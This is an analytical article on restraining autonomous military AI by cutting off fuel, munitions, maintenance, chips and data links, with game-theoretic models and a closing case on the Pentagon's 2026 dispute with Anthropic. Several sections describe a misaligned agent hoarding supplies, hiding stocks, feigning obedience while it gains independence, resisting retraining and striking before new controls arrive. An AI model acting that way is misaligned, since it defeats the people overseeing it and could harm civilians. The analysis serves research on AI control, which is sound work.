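# Supply, power, computing and communications as restraints on autonomous military AI

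## What does it mean to restrain a military AI through its supplies?

Armed forces are putting artificial intelligence into drones, aircraft, command centres and computer networks, and a few of these systems already act without a person directing them. If one of them stopped doing what its state wanted, it would still need fuel or electricity, ammunition, repair, computer chips and, often, a data link. At present, people provide most of these things. Restraint through supply is the idea that the state could keep some control over a system that no longer follows orders by withholding what it needs. The subject draws on military logistics, the study of coercion between states, and AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI systems under human control.

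A cut-off is a deliberate stop to one or more of the supplies. It can physically stop a machine, or the threat of it can change what the machine does. These two effects need separate arguments.

### Autonomous weapons and military agents

An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. This wording follows Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapons. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023) reports that the official definition includes weapons that an operator watches and can override, as long as they can attack without waiting for the operator. The International Committee of the Red Cross uses nearly the same definition. Outlook India's *Who Decides What Gets Hit?* (2026) reports that the weapons the committee means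 use sensors to detect heat, movement, shape or speed and compare the readings with a target profile that someone defined beforehand.

Hindustan Times' *A drone picked its own target, and killed three in Ukraine*, which draws on a New York Times investigation, describes a Russian attack on the Ukrainian region of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. About six small fixed-wing drones flew towards a petrol station 14 km from the front line. They had cameras but no antenna through which an operator could have steered them. In the wreckage of two, investigators found a Jetson Orin, a small Nvidia computer that sells for $249 and up. The software on one drone selected a target, most likely the station's propane tanks, but the drone missed, hit the wall of an apartment building and killed three people. Observers disagree about how autonomous this was. Kateryna Bondar, of the Center for Strategic and International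 Studies, called it fully autonomous targeting. Salon's *Russia‑Ukraine war is accelerating the dangerous race toward fully autonomous drones* (2026) rates it a step below that, because people had chosen the petrol station as the target area. The drone still seems to meet the American definition, since nobody picked the object it attacked.

A military AI agent is an AI system that plans and acts over time for a military. This category only partly overlaps with autonomous weapons. The Zaporizhzhia drone was an autonomous weapon but barely an agent, since its planning did not extend beyond one flight. A program that schedules air raids for a commander may be a capable agent without being a weapon. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published by Just Security, notes that defence contractors now speak of "agentic warfare", meaning AI that plans, tests and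 carries out actions in several steps, and that it is unclear where this would fall among the Pentagon's categories.

An agent is misaligned when it pursues aims that differ from those its state intends. It need not be hostile: an agent rewarded in training for silencing enemy radars might keep attacking them after a ceasefire because its training never included one. An agent can also be dangerous because it malfunctions. One specialist interviewed for UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* worried about a drone that flies 200 km on its own and, through an error on the way, becomes a danger to friendly troops or civilians. Either kind of agent stops when it runs out of fuel, so the people who withhold the fuel do not have to work out whether it is misaligned or faulty.

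### Where the agent runs

What a state can cut off depends on where the agent's software runs. Some agents run on board the vehicle, as in the YFQ-44A, an uncrewed jet that Anduril makes for the US Air Force. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 the pilot of an F-22 gave the jet broad tactical directives in flight, and its software carried them out. An agent of this sort travels with its aircraft and depends on the same fuel.

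Other agents run in a military data centre and could direct vehicles from there. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes the Pentagon's plan for a network of AI agents that would help commanders manage a battle, with people still judging every target. Targeting doctrine that the US military approved in April 2026 refers to future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". If such an agent directed drones, its state could cut off the data centre's power, the drones' fuel and ammunition, or both.

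Other military AI agents operate within computer networks. *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0* (Kott, Théron and colleagues, 2019) presents a NATO research group's design for a defensive program that sits on the computers of a vehicle or ship, hunts enemy malware there, and acts alone when jamming or radio silence cuts it off from human experts. It could delete or quarantine software only on the computer where it resides. The group knew of no agent with these capabilities that had already been built. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) discusses offensive agents that would plan and carry out cyberattacks by themselves, probably against electricity, fuel and water systems. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*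 notes that, before its 2023 revision, the Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons exempted cyber weapons from the senior review it required for autonomous weapons.

### The five dependencies

Agents in all these places draw on some or all of five kinds of supply.

- Energy. An uncrewed jet burns fuel that refineries make and a ground crew pumps. A data centre takes its electricity from a power company or from generators that somebody has to refuel.
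- Munitions. An armed drone that has fired its missiles needs more from a depot, and a crew to load them. A one-way attack drone is itself the munition, so every further strike needs another drone from the factory.
- Maintenance. Engines, rotors and sensors wear out, and military mechanics replace them with parts from the manufacturer.
- Computing. The drones at Zaporizhzhia relied on a module that Nvidia, an American company, designs for civilian robotics.
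- Communications. Russian troops used Starlink satellite terminals without authorisation until their operator, the American company SpaceX, cut them off in February 2026.

In the last two cases the supplier was not the state that used the weapon. Nvidia says that it does not sell the Jetson modules in Russia, though resellers stock them. A government can withhold only what it supplies, so some of the power to restrain an agent may belong to a foreign firm, or to nobody once the part is on the open market. A designer can also remove a dependency altogether, as with the Zaporizhzhia drones, which had no data link.

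### The argument from logistics

Dubber and Lazar argue that if people lose control of an autonomous weapon, it can do only limited damage because it still depends on fuel, ammunition and maintenance. They therefore describe a single rogue platform as "more like an industrial accident than a catastrophic loss-of-control scenario". They argue that this limit does not apply to software agents, which can copy themselves across networks and strike without fuel, munitions or maintenance.

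Dubber and Lazar make the claim about physical weapons in one paragraph of a paper on cyberattack. They use it to explain why they think military ethicists have worried too much about killer robots and too little about code, and they don't quantify "only so much" damage. The reasoning holds up well for the Zaporizhzhia drone, which had one warhead and one flight, so the harm, though terrible for three families, could go no further.

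In other cases, the argument depends on two further conditions. First, the people who fuel and arm the weapon have to notice that something is wrong and stop supplying it. They will notice if it attacks its own side, but they may not if its conduct looks like ordinary war. Second, the weapon must carry too few supplies to cause the damage people fear without being resupplied. A platform with nuclear weapons doesn't meet this condition because it can cause a catastrophe with what it already carries. For strategic weapons, Dubber and Lazar rely on physical controls and human overrides instead of logistics.

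The word "single" also matters. The US Air Force wants more than 150 uncrewed combat jets by the end of the decade, and Hindustan Times reports that it can load new tactics into the YFQ-44A as software updates, without changing the aircraft. A fault in such an update could reach many aircraft at once, all fuelled and armed. A fleet with that fault would be far more serious than an industrial accident, even though it would also run out of supplies eventually.

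### Stopping an agent and threatening it

Disablement means physically stopping an agent, whatever it wants or expects. Coercion means changing an agent's choices by threatening it with a consequence it wants to avoid, such as cutting off its supplies.

If the software of a drone of the Zaporizhzhia type began to pick out ambulances as targets, its unit could disable the drone by refusing to fuel or charge it. Threatening to cut off supplies unless the drone left ambulances alone would have no effect. Software of this sort, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman explained to UNN, compares camera images with examples that people loaded earlier and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to steer towards a match. It does not forecast future supplies, which a one-way drone would not need anyway, so the threat could not alter its choice of target.

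Coercion would need a different kind of agent. Suppose an agent in a data centre has to keep an air campaign going for three months. It must forecast fuel, spare parts and its own electricity, because its plans fail without them. An officer tells it that the power will go off on Friday unless it drops a certain class of target. Every plan that keeps those targets now includes an outage and is expected to achieve less, so the agent may choose a plan that leaves them out. We can say that an agent foresees a cut-off and cares about it if it includes the cut-off in its predictions and ranks the plans that lead there lower as a result. Whether a given threat succeeds also depends on other conditions, such as whether the agent expects the officer to carry it out.

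Disablement depends only on physics, so an engineer can estimate its effect from a fuel gauge and a rate of consumption. Coercion depends on what goes on inside the agent, which is much harder to check. Even if a state has shown that it can disable its drones by cutting off their supplies, it still needs separate evidence that it can influence them.

Disabling an agent by cutting off its supplies also does nothing about the harm it causes while its stocks last, and it deprives the state of a weapon that it may need in the middle of a war. A successful threat to cut off supplies would work at once and leave the agent in service. But an agent with enough foresight to respond to a threat could also, unlike the simple drone, prepare for one, for instance by hoarding fuel or by acting before the supply stops.

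### How much of this exists

Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars from the early 1990s, and Just Security observes that it arguably met the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon. A 2021 United Nations report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya attacking retreating forces with no data link to an operator. Some analysts interpreted this as full autonomy, which the manufacturer disputes. The case is stronger for Russia's V2U, which Ukrainian intelligence describes as an autonomous munition that Russia first used in February 2025. Salon reports that the variants recovered late that year no longer contained the communications equipment that would suggest an operator controlled them.

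Far more often, an operator in Ukraine or Russia designates the target, and software keeps the drone locked onto it for the last seconds after jamming has cut the radio link. Ukraine's defence ministry said in September 2026 that successful strikes with AI guidance had risen tenfold since the start of the year. There are no reliable counts, but reports lead Salon to think that drones with such functions are a small percentage of the millions both sides have used.

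The Pentagon told Bloomberg, in the report NDTV carried, that its AI does not select or strike targets by itself, though the new doctrine says future wars "may require" fully autonomous systems. Neither American policy nor any treaty would block such systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) stresses that American policy has never required a human in the loop. In November 2026 the parties to the UN convention on certain conventional weapons gave a group of experts two years to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons but, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one.

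There is much less evidence about agents that plan over longer periods. Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence, as of 2025, that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous cyber agent of the kind they describe. There is also no known case of a military AI agent bargaining with its state, over supplies or anything else. Long experience shows that machines stop when they run out of fuel, but the idea that a state could coerce an AI agent through its supplies so far rests only on theory and analogy.

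Even the misaligned military agent is a conjecture. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) ask whether smaller wars make a loss of control over advanced AI more likely. They call this the most speculative of their three hypotheses and decline to quantify it. But they find it plausible that a hard-pressed army would rush less aligned systems into service if safety measures slowed it down or made it less capable. An army's preference for predictable weapons would make this less likely.

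## When does dependence give a state leverage over an agent?

A state has leverage over an agent if it can coerce the agent by threatening to withhold something the agent depends on. Sociologists, economists and scholars of war have studied when dependence gives one party power over another, but they wrote about people and governments, which have foresight a simple drone lacks.

### Power as the other side's dependence

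In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) treated power as a property of a relationship, since the same person may dominate one acquaintance and give way to another. In his equation, A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. That dependence rises with how much B wants what A can grant or deny, and falls as it becomes easier for B to get it elsewhere. In one of his examples, the only lender has power over all the home builders who need loans, and they would welcome any new lender.

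By Emerson's reasoning, a fuel depot gives a state power over an agent only if the agent needs fuel for its plans and can't get it elsewhere. The state also depends on the agent, perhaps for air defence, and this gives the agent some power over the state. Emerson measured a party's advantage as its power minus the other party's, so a state that owned all the fuel could still be the weaker side.

He went on to list four changes that reduce the stronger party's advantage, and each has a counterpart in a military.

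- The weaker party comes to want less of what the stronger one provides. An agent might shift to plans that burn less fuel.
- The weaker party finds other sources, such as solar panels or captured stocks.
- The stronger party comes to value the weaker one more. This happens when an army builds its operations around an agent.
- The stronger party loses its alternatives. A state that has disbanded its human drone crews has nobody to put in the agent's place. Emerson was thinking of coalitions such as trade unions, and several agents that refused together would have the same effect.

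The last two can happen without any action by the agent. A defence ministry could lose much of its leverage through ordinary budget decisions, even if ownership of the fuel does not change.

The economist Albert Hirschman applied similar reasoning to trade in 1945. He described an "influence effect", by which a dominant state structures its trade so that disruptions hurt its partners, as Eichengreen recounts in *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945*. On this account, a state can build dependence on purpose. An army could do this with weapons, for instance by ordering drones that accept only batteries from its own depots.

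Emerson's evidence came from people, mainly from research into small groups. He reported two experiments in which members conformed more when they cared more about the group and less when other groups accepted them. He left the question of exactly how wants and alternatives combine to future experiments, so a state can use his equation to predict whether its power over an agent will rise or fall, but not by how much.

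### What a threat needs besides force

Disabling an agent and coercing it correspond to what the economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Diplomacy of Violence*, called brute force and coercion. Brute force works on weeds and floods as well as on armies, but it can achieve only what needs no cooperation. In his example from unarmed combat, a blow can disable a man, but to make him walk to jail, his captor needs a hold that hurts while he resists and stops hurting when he walks. Similarly, a state can ground a drone unit by withholding fuel, but it can't make the unit defend a bridge that way.

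Coercion works only if the victim has something to lose, understands which behaviour brings the harm and which avoids it, and believes that complying will avoid it. Schelling adds that the two sides' interests can't be completely opposed. Some outcome must satisfy the party making the threat and also be one the victim prefers to the punishment.

He applies this to drivers who compete for the same stretch of road, each hoping that the other driver sees him and doesn't want to damage his own car. He concludes that "the threat of pure damage will not work against an unmanned vehicle." He meant a vehicle with nobody in it to be frightened, which still describes the Zaporizhzhia drones but may not describe an agent that plans a campaign.

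Schelling also noticed that the same act can be coercion at one level of command and plain force at another. The bombs that fell on London in 1940 might have frightened people into fleeing, but to Churchill a late or frightened workforce reduced efficiency and gave him no reason to yield. An agent that runs fifty drone units would be in Churchill's position if its state cut off fuel to one of them, because it could accept the lost output, redeploy its remaining drones and carry on.

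From these accounts we can derive four conditions for leverage through supplies:

- The agent values continued operation.
- The agent cannot replace the supply before the shortage stops it.
- The agent expects the state to carry out the cut-off if it defies the state.
- The agent expects the state to go on supplying it if it complies.

If any of these conditions is not met, the threat fails, though a cut-off may still stop the machine. An agent can meet the condition about valuing operation without anything like a fear of death, because an outage hinders any aim that takes time to achieve.

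### How long the agent can hold out

Endurance is how long a system keeps working after a cut-off. The number of days each stock lasts is its size divided by its net daily use, which is what the system consumes minus what it can produce or collect for itself. The stock that runs out first is the binding shortage, and the time it lasts is the system's endurance.

Suppose a planning agent runs a unit with 200 attack drones and uses up 20 a day. The unit has 6 days of fuel for the generator that charges the drones, and 30 days of spare parts. The drones would last 200 ÷ 20 = 10 days, but after 6 days nothing can charge them, so the unit's endurance is 6 days and fuel is the binding shortage.

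If the unit gets solar panels that cover all its charging, fuel no longer limits it, and it can last 10 days before the drones run out. Panels that cover only half the charging would give the same endurance, because the fuel would last 12 days and the drones would still run out first. With the full set of panels and another 400 drones, the unit could last 30 days, when the drones and spare parts would run out together. Without any panels, the extra drones would add nothing, because the unit would still run out of fuel on day 6.

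A state that wants to keep its leverage should therefore watch the binding shortage. In this example a modest purchase of solar panels matters more than hundreds of extra drones, until the panels arrive and the drones become the thing to watch. (The figures are invented, and real weapons differ widely.)

### When complying pays

Now suppose that the unit has been striking a class of target that the state wants it to leave alone, and that the campaign has 50 days left. We can score the agent's plans in points, with more points for the plans it prefers. If it defies the state and keeps striking all its targets, it earns 2 points a day, or 100 in all if the state never cuts it off. If it complies, it earns 1 point a day, or 50 in all.

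Let T be the endurance in days and q the chance, as the agent sees it, that defiance leads to a cut-off. After a cut-off the agent can go on for T days and earns 2T points. Defiance is then worth 2Tq + 100(1 − q) on average, and the agent complies if this is at most 50. Rearranging gives the chance of a cut-off that the state needs:

q ≥ 50 ÷ (100 − 2T)

q must reach 0.57 with an endurance of 6 days, 0.63 with 10 days and 0.83 with 20 days. At 25 days the agent is indifferent even if the cut-off is certain, and beyond that no threat is enough. The unit with 30 days of supplies would earn 60 points from defiance even if it knew that the cut-off was coming, compared with 50 for complying. The state could still disable this unit by cutting it off and waiting a month, but threatening to do so would no longer influence the unit.

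Measuring an agent's endurance in days can overstate the state's leverage, because an agent that expects to be cut off may use its supplies faster. At 20 drones and 2 points a day, each drone is worth a tenth of a point. If an agent with 6 days of fuel launched all 200 drones in that time, it would earn 20 points instead of 12, and the state would need the same 0.63 as against a unit with 10 days of supplies. The state therefore needs to know how much the agent can do before its supplies run out, as well as how long they will last.

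The size of the demand matters at least as much. If the state asks the agent to give up only a few targets, so that compliance is still worth 80 points, a 0.23 chance of a fuel cutoff is enough to make the unit with 6 days of fuel comply. If the state asks for nearly everything and leaves the agent only 10 points, no threat of a cutoff will work, because the agent can earn 12 before it stops. An agent whose only aim is to destroy radars has no reason to accept fuel on condition that it leaves radars alone. This is Schelling's point about completely opposed interests. The threat therefore works best where the disagreement is small, and is less useful against a badly misaligned agent.

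Retraining might help the state coerce an agent. Emerson described a process he called cost reduction, in which the weaker party's values change so that obeying becomes less painful. For an AI agent, this would mean further training that makes the permitted targets worth more to it. If training raised the value of compliance from 50 to 80, the threat the state needs would fall from 0.57 to 0.23. An agent with enough foresight might resist such training, but even partial success would make the agent easier to coerce.

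### What happens to an agent that obeys

The analysis so far assumes the agent is certain that the state will keep supplying it if it complies. But the agent's reason to believe this, called assurance, may be weak. Let r be the agent's estimate of the chance that the state cuts it off anyway. An agent that complies and still loses its supplies earns 1 point a day for T days and then nothing. For the unit with 6 days of fuel, an r of 0.5 lowers the value of complying from 50 points to 28.

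The condition for compliance then becomes:

q ≥ 25 ÷ (50 − T) + r ÷ 2

For every ten percentage points of doubt about the state's good faith, the state needs the chance of a cut-off to be five points higher. The table gives the required chance at different levels of endurance and doubt.

| Endurance | No doubt (r = 0) | Some doubt (r = 0.2) | Even odds (r = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
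| 10 days | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| 20 days | 0.83 | 0.93 | No threat suffices |
| 30 days | No threat suffices | No threat suffices | No threat suffices |

An agent that thinks a cut-off is equally likely whether or not it complies will never comply, however likely the cut-off is. A state therefore gains nothing by making its threats more frightening unless it also ties them more closely to the agent's conduct.

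An agent may have good reason to doubt the state's promise to keep it in service if it complies. By complying under threat, it reveals that it would otherwise have disobeyed, and a sensible commander who learns this will want to replace it. The promise is therefore least believable when the agent needs coercing. To make the promise believable, the state has to bind itself in some way to keep a suspect agent in service, which many people would think is a bad idea.

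In *The Art of Commitment*, Schelling distinguishes deterrence, a threat meant to stop someone from starting something, from what he calls compellence, a threat meant to make someone act or withdraw. Assurances come more easily with deterrence, because each day that the opponent stays back and nobody shoots confirms the bargain. Someone who has retreated a mile under threat has no such proof that a demand for a second mile won't follow.

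A state that supplies an agent has more leverage if it sets its rules in advance. If the rule from the first day is that a unit loses its resupply when it strikes a hospital, every ordinary delivery is evidence that good conduct keeps the fuel coming. A state that makes its first demand only after the agent has misbehaved has no such record. Schelling notes that governments trying to end rebellions and strikes often have to make a believable offer of amnesty before anyone will give in.

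### Deadlines

A state can stop deliveries first and promise to resume them when the agent complies, instead of only threatening a cut-off. Schelling thinks this kind of pressure has advantages, since nobody gets hurt on the first day and the other side has to decide whether to let the damage build up. He gives the example of a landlord who turns off a tenant's water and electricity instead of evicting him. He also cites President Truman, who got French troops out of an Italian valley in 1945 by stopping their army's supplies.

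In the worked example, the agent would know that the cut-off was real, so q would no longer be in doubt. But if the state's offer stays open indefinitely, the agent does best to delay complying until its supplies run out. With 6 days of fuel, it can strike the forbidden targets for 6 days, earn 12 points, then comply for the remaining 44 days and finish with 56, compared with 50 for complying at once. With 30 days of supplies, the same strategy earns 80. An open-ended cut-off would therefore get compliance only on the day the supplies ran out, when it would have disabled the unit anyway.

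A state that cuts off an agent's supplies to make it comply needs to set a deadline, after which it won't restore them even if the agent gives in. Without a deadline, Schelling says, compellence is only a posture, and "tomorrow never comes". The deadline must also leave enough time to comply. If an agent needs a day to recall its drones or to plan again without the forbidden targets, a one-hour deadline gives it no reason to try. Finally, the deadline has to be believable, and it may not be if the state badly wants the unit back.

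### Would the state really do it?

Branislav Slantchev defines a credible threat as one that the threatener would have an interest in carrying out after the opponent has refused. Threats to cut off supplies in wartime often fail this test because carrying them out would disarm the state that made them.

Suppose the state values the unit's proper strikes at 3 a day and the harm from its forbidden strikes at 4 a day. Cutting the unit off then leaves the state better off by 1 for each day the unit would otherwise have kept operating. If the enemy attacks and the proper strikes become worth 6 a day, cutting the unit off leaves the state worse off by 2 a day, so the state would rather tolerate the forbidden strikes. An agent that can follow the fighting can make the same calculation. It would expect the state not to carry out its threat during an enemy offensive, and could wait until then to disobey.

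The state must also be able to bear the cut-off for as long as it takes to work, as Schelling says of compellence in general. This may be hard when people rely on the same supply as the agent. For example, the generator that charges the drones may also run nearby soldiers' radios.

Leverage is also harder to use against small violations. Schelling describes a child told not to go into the water, who puts his feet in, then stands up, then wades, until his parents are calling to him not to swim out of sight. An agent could extend its strikes a kilometre beyond the permitted area, then another, with no single step bad enough to justify disarming a unit during a war. It could learn to do this by trial and error, without planning it, if its training rewards extra targets and nobody reacts to small violations.

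In peacetime, a state can keep human crews who could take over the unit's work. It has to pay for them every year, but with them it would lose less by cutting the unit off, which makes its threat to do so more believable. It can also choose a narrower cut-off, such as withholding one type of munition while still delivering fuel. Or it can make the cut-off automatic, so that nobody has to decide on it in a crisis. For computing, an operating licence would do this. The licence is a signed permission that expires, and without a valid one a locked chip stops working or slows down.

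### What the state cannot see

The state in the example knows how much fuel the agent has and how the agent ranks its plans. A real state might know neither. *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* compares the party making a demand to a poker player who sees only his own cards. In 1939 Stalin's negotiators spent several months trying to find out what Finland would give up, and once pointed to a map and asked about an island.

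Suppose the state believes the unit has 6 days of fuel, and persuades the agent that the chance of a cut-off is 0.6. If the state is right about the fuel, that is enough to make the agent comply. But if the agent has hidden batteries that extend its supply to 10 days, it will comply only if it thinks the chance is at least 0.63, so it refuses. The state must then either carry out a cut-off it hoped to avoid or back down.

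Both sides would do better if the agent disclosed its hidden batteries and the state demanded less. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) explains why such disclosures often don't happen. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. If Japan had announced that its army was good, the Russians would have had no reason to believe it, and if it had explained how it meant to win, it would have spoiled the plan. An agent with hidden batteries is in a similar position. The state can discount a bare claim to have them, and if the agent proves the claim by revealing where they are, the state can take them.

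Unlike Russia, the state may be able to inspect its own unit's stocks, but this won't reveal how the agent ranks its plans.

### When dependence is fading

The worked example treats endurance as fixed, but every delivery of panels or batteries changes it. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, studied two states when one of them is growing stronger. Both would gain from an agreement, because fighting destroys part of what they are fighting over. To avoid war, the rising state may have to promise the other a generous share for years ahead, but once it has grown strong, it will have reason to break the promise. The state that is stronger now can foresee this and may decide to fight while it still has the advantage, even if neither side is hiding anything.

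In the simplest version, which Powell takes from Fearon, fighting destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, and the rising side's chance of winning is about to increase by an amount Δ. If the states care about the future nearly as much as about the present, the declining side prefers to fight at once when:

Δ(1 − d) > d

Suppose a state and an agent dispute how much the agent may do without permission. The state would win an open contest today with a probability of 0.8, but the contest would destroy a fifth of what is at stake through lost weapons and lost time. If the full stake is worth 1, acting now is worth 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 to the state. Suppose also that the agent's chance of winning will rise from 0.2 to 0.5 once it has its own power supply and larger stocks. It could then insist on at least 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, leaving the state at most 0.60, so the state does better to act now. If the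 agent's chance were going to rise only to 0.4, the state could keep 0.68 by waiting and would have no reason to act early. In this example, the state does better to act early only if the agent's chance will rise by more than 0.25.

The same formula shows why a state might let its leverage lapse. If a contest would destroy half of what is at stake, as it might in the middle of a war, acting early is not worthwhile, however much the agent's power would increase. A state at war would then delay, and by the end of the war it might have lost its leverage.

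Gradual change makes delay more likely. Powell reports another of Fearon's models, in which each concession makes the rising side a little stronger and leads to the next demand. As long as power shifts smoothly, the other side keeps conceding and nobody fights. A sudden jump in power, such as the one that comes with control of a mountain pass, can lead to war. An army that adds a few batteries a month to its drone units is shifting power smoothly. The last usable threat disappears when endurance passes 25 days, but no sudden change marks that day.

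An agent that is becoming less dependent on its state has reason to comply for now and build up its stocks, because it will be able to refuse later at less risk. Until then, it would obey just as an agent that shares the state's aims would, so the state could not tell the two apart by a good record of obedience. Supply requests might reveal the difference if the agent kept asking for more fuel than its missions needed.

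This prediction rests on models of states, and history has not always matched it. Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War* that the models of Fearon and Powell imply that rising states will keep the peace while their power grows, yet Germany and Japan entered the Second World War when they were weak and rising. An agent that is gaining independence might also strike sooner than would serve its own goals. That would harm whoever it attacked, but it would reveal the problem while the state could still cut the agent off.

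### When new restraints are on the way

If the state is about to increase its control over an agent, the agent has a reason to act before its own position weakens. For example, if the state announces that every unit will get locked chips next spring, a misaligned agent can infer that its position will never be better than it is now. By Powell's reasoning, the danger grows with the size and speed of the change. The state could reduce this danger by adding the restraints in small steps. It could also install them without notice, though an agent that had seen this happen once would have less reason to believe the state's later promises.

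A first-mover advantage makes this worse. Fearon describes two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight, but each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other to keep the peace. He shows that no agreement can enforce itself if attacking first raises a side's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined costs of fighting.

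Suppose that the agent would prevail with a probability of 0.6 if it moved while its stocks were full, and 0.2 if the state stopped its supplies first. If a contest would inflict losses on each side worth 0.15 of what is at stake, the combined losses are 0.3. This is less than the 0.4 difference between the two probabilities, so under any agreement at least one side would do better by moving first. If the losses would be 0.25 each, both sides would keep an agreement that gave the agent between 0.35 and 0.45 of what is at stake.

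Fearon doubted that first-strike advantages often cause wars in this pure form. He found that European leaders didn't reason this way even in July 1914, when they held extreme views about the value of attacking first. He thought such advantages were more likely to aggravate other disputes by leaving less room for agreement. Between a state and an agent, first-strike advantages would probably make weak assurance and hidden stocks more dangerous than either would be alone.

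Some recent work applies these ideas to AI, but with governments as the parties under threat. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which states threaten to use cyberattacks or strikes on data centres to sabotage any rival's project that seeks dominance through AI. They also warn that fear of a rival's breakthrough could tempt a state to act while it still can, and they recall that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The forum essay *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* uses Fearon's two explanations, private information and commitment problems, to argue that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. In both cases, a government has to understand the threat. Sabotage would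 disable the AI, and the prospect of it would coerce the officials in charge.

### How one might test for leverage

An experimenter could test these conditions for leverage on a language model that manages a simulated drone unit. If the model can be coerced through its supplies, it should comply more often when a cut-off is more likely. It should comply less often when it has larger stocks, when the demand is greater, or when earlier agents in the simulation lost their supplies after obeying. The experimenter would also need a version in which the cut-off comes whatever the model does. If the model complies just as readily in that version, it is responding mainly to the tone of the order or to its training in obedience, rather than to the state's control over its supplies.

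Even a clean result would be weak evidence about weapons in service, because losing simulated fuel has no effect on a model outside the simulation, and the model may recognise that it is being tested. A planning agent in a command centre would be the military system most like the model in the experiment, but its aims would depend on its own training, and its estimate of q on what it had seen its own army do.

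## What happened when armed forces were cut off by their suppliers?

No state is known to have coerced an AI agent through its supplies, so the evidence has to come from disputes between people. Truman succeeded when he stopped supplies to the French army in 1945, but he demanded only that it leave one valley. SpaceX offered Russian troops no such bargain when it cut off their Starlink access in February 2026, because they had never had permission to use the service.

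A third case concerns the supply of AI itself. In 2026 the Pentagon fell out with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, over what the armed forces could use them for. Records from two lawsuits show what each side could withhold, and press reports show how long the military took to manage without Claude.

### The dispute over Claude

Claude is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of data that produces text. When it has access to tools, it can also carry out tasks without step-by-step direction. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence and intelligence agencies have used it since 2024. The terms for military users allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and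 lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, which covered autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that lawmakers had not foreseen when they wrote existing laws. Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, called these concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department.

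On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. The second threat implied that the military needed Claude, which was inconsistent with the first.

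Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. The next day at 3:47 p.m., over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and others. Hegseth then forbade military contractors to do any business with the company.

Anthropic had withheld only its permission for two uses, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The Pentagon responded by ending its business with Anthropic, which meant cutting its own forces off from a product they were using.

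### Why the threat did not work

Anthropic gave the courts evidence that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company still kept its two restrictions.

One likely reason the threat failed is that it demanded so much. Anthropic told the California court that giving up the limits "would erode the very purpose for which our company was founded", which puts it in roughly the same position as the agent whose only aim is to destroy radars. Anthropic did give up other restrictions, which apparently mattered less to it, but it did so before the ultimatum, so those concessions are not evidence that the threat worked.

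Anthropic may also have refused because it doubted that complying would end the trouble. The two courts disagree about what the Pentagon was punishing. The California judge, Rita Lin, found that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, found that they acted because Anthropic refused a contract term they considered essential, according to *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026). If Judge Lin is right, a company that signed but kept criticising the government could still have expected punishment, so the threat gave Anthropic less reason to sign. On the appeals court's account, the penalty was clearly tied to refusing the term, and Anthropic preferred the penalty to signing.

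Officials also kept negotiating after carrying out the threat. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally made the designation, his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract. He wrote that the two sides were "very close" and that he was running out of time. They did not reach an agreement.

### Seven months to remove a model

Some civilian agencies stopped using Claude almost immediately. The Office of Personnel Management, which handles the government's staffing, blocked it on the day of Trump's order, and the Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week.

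The armed forces took far longer. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February, the day after the order, and American forces were using Claude in the campaign. In mid-March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing Anthropic's products in those operations, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). By 10 September, Michael said the move was about 90% complete, as Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

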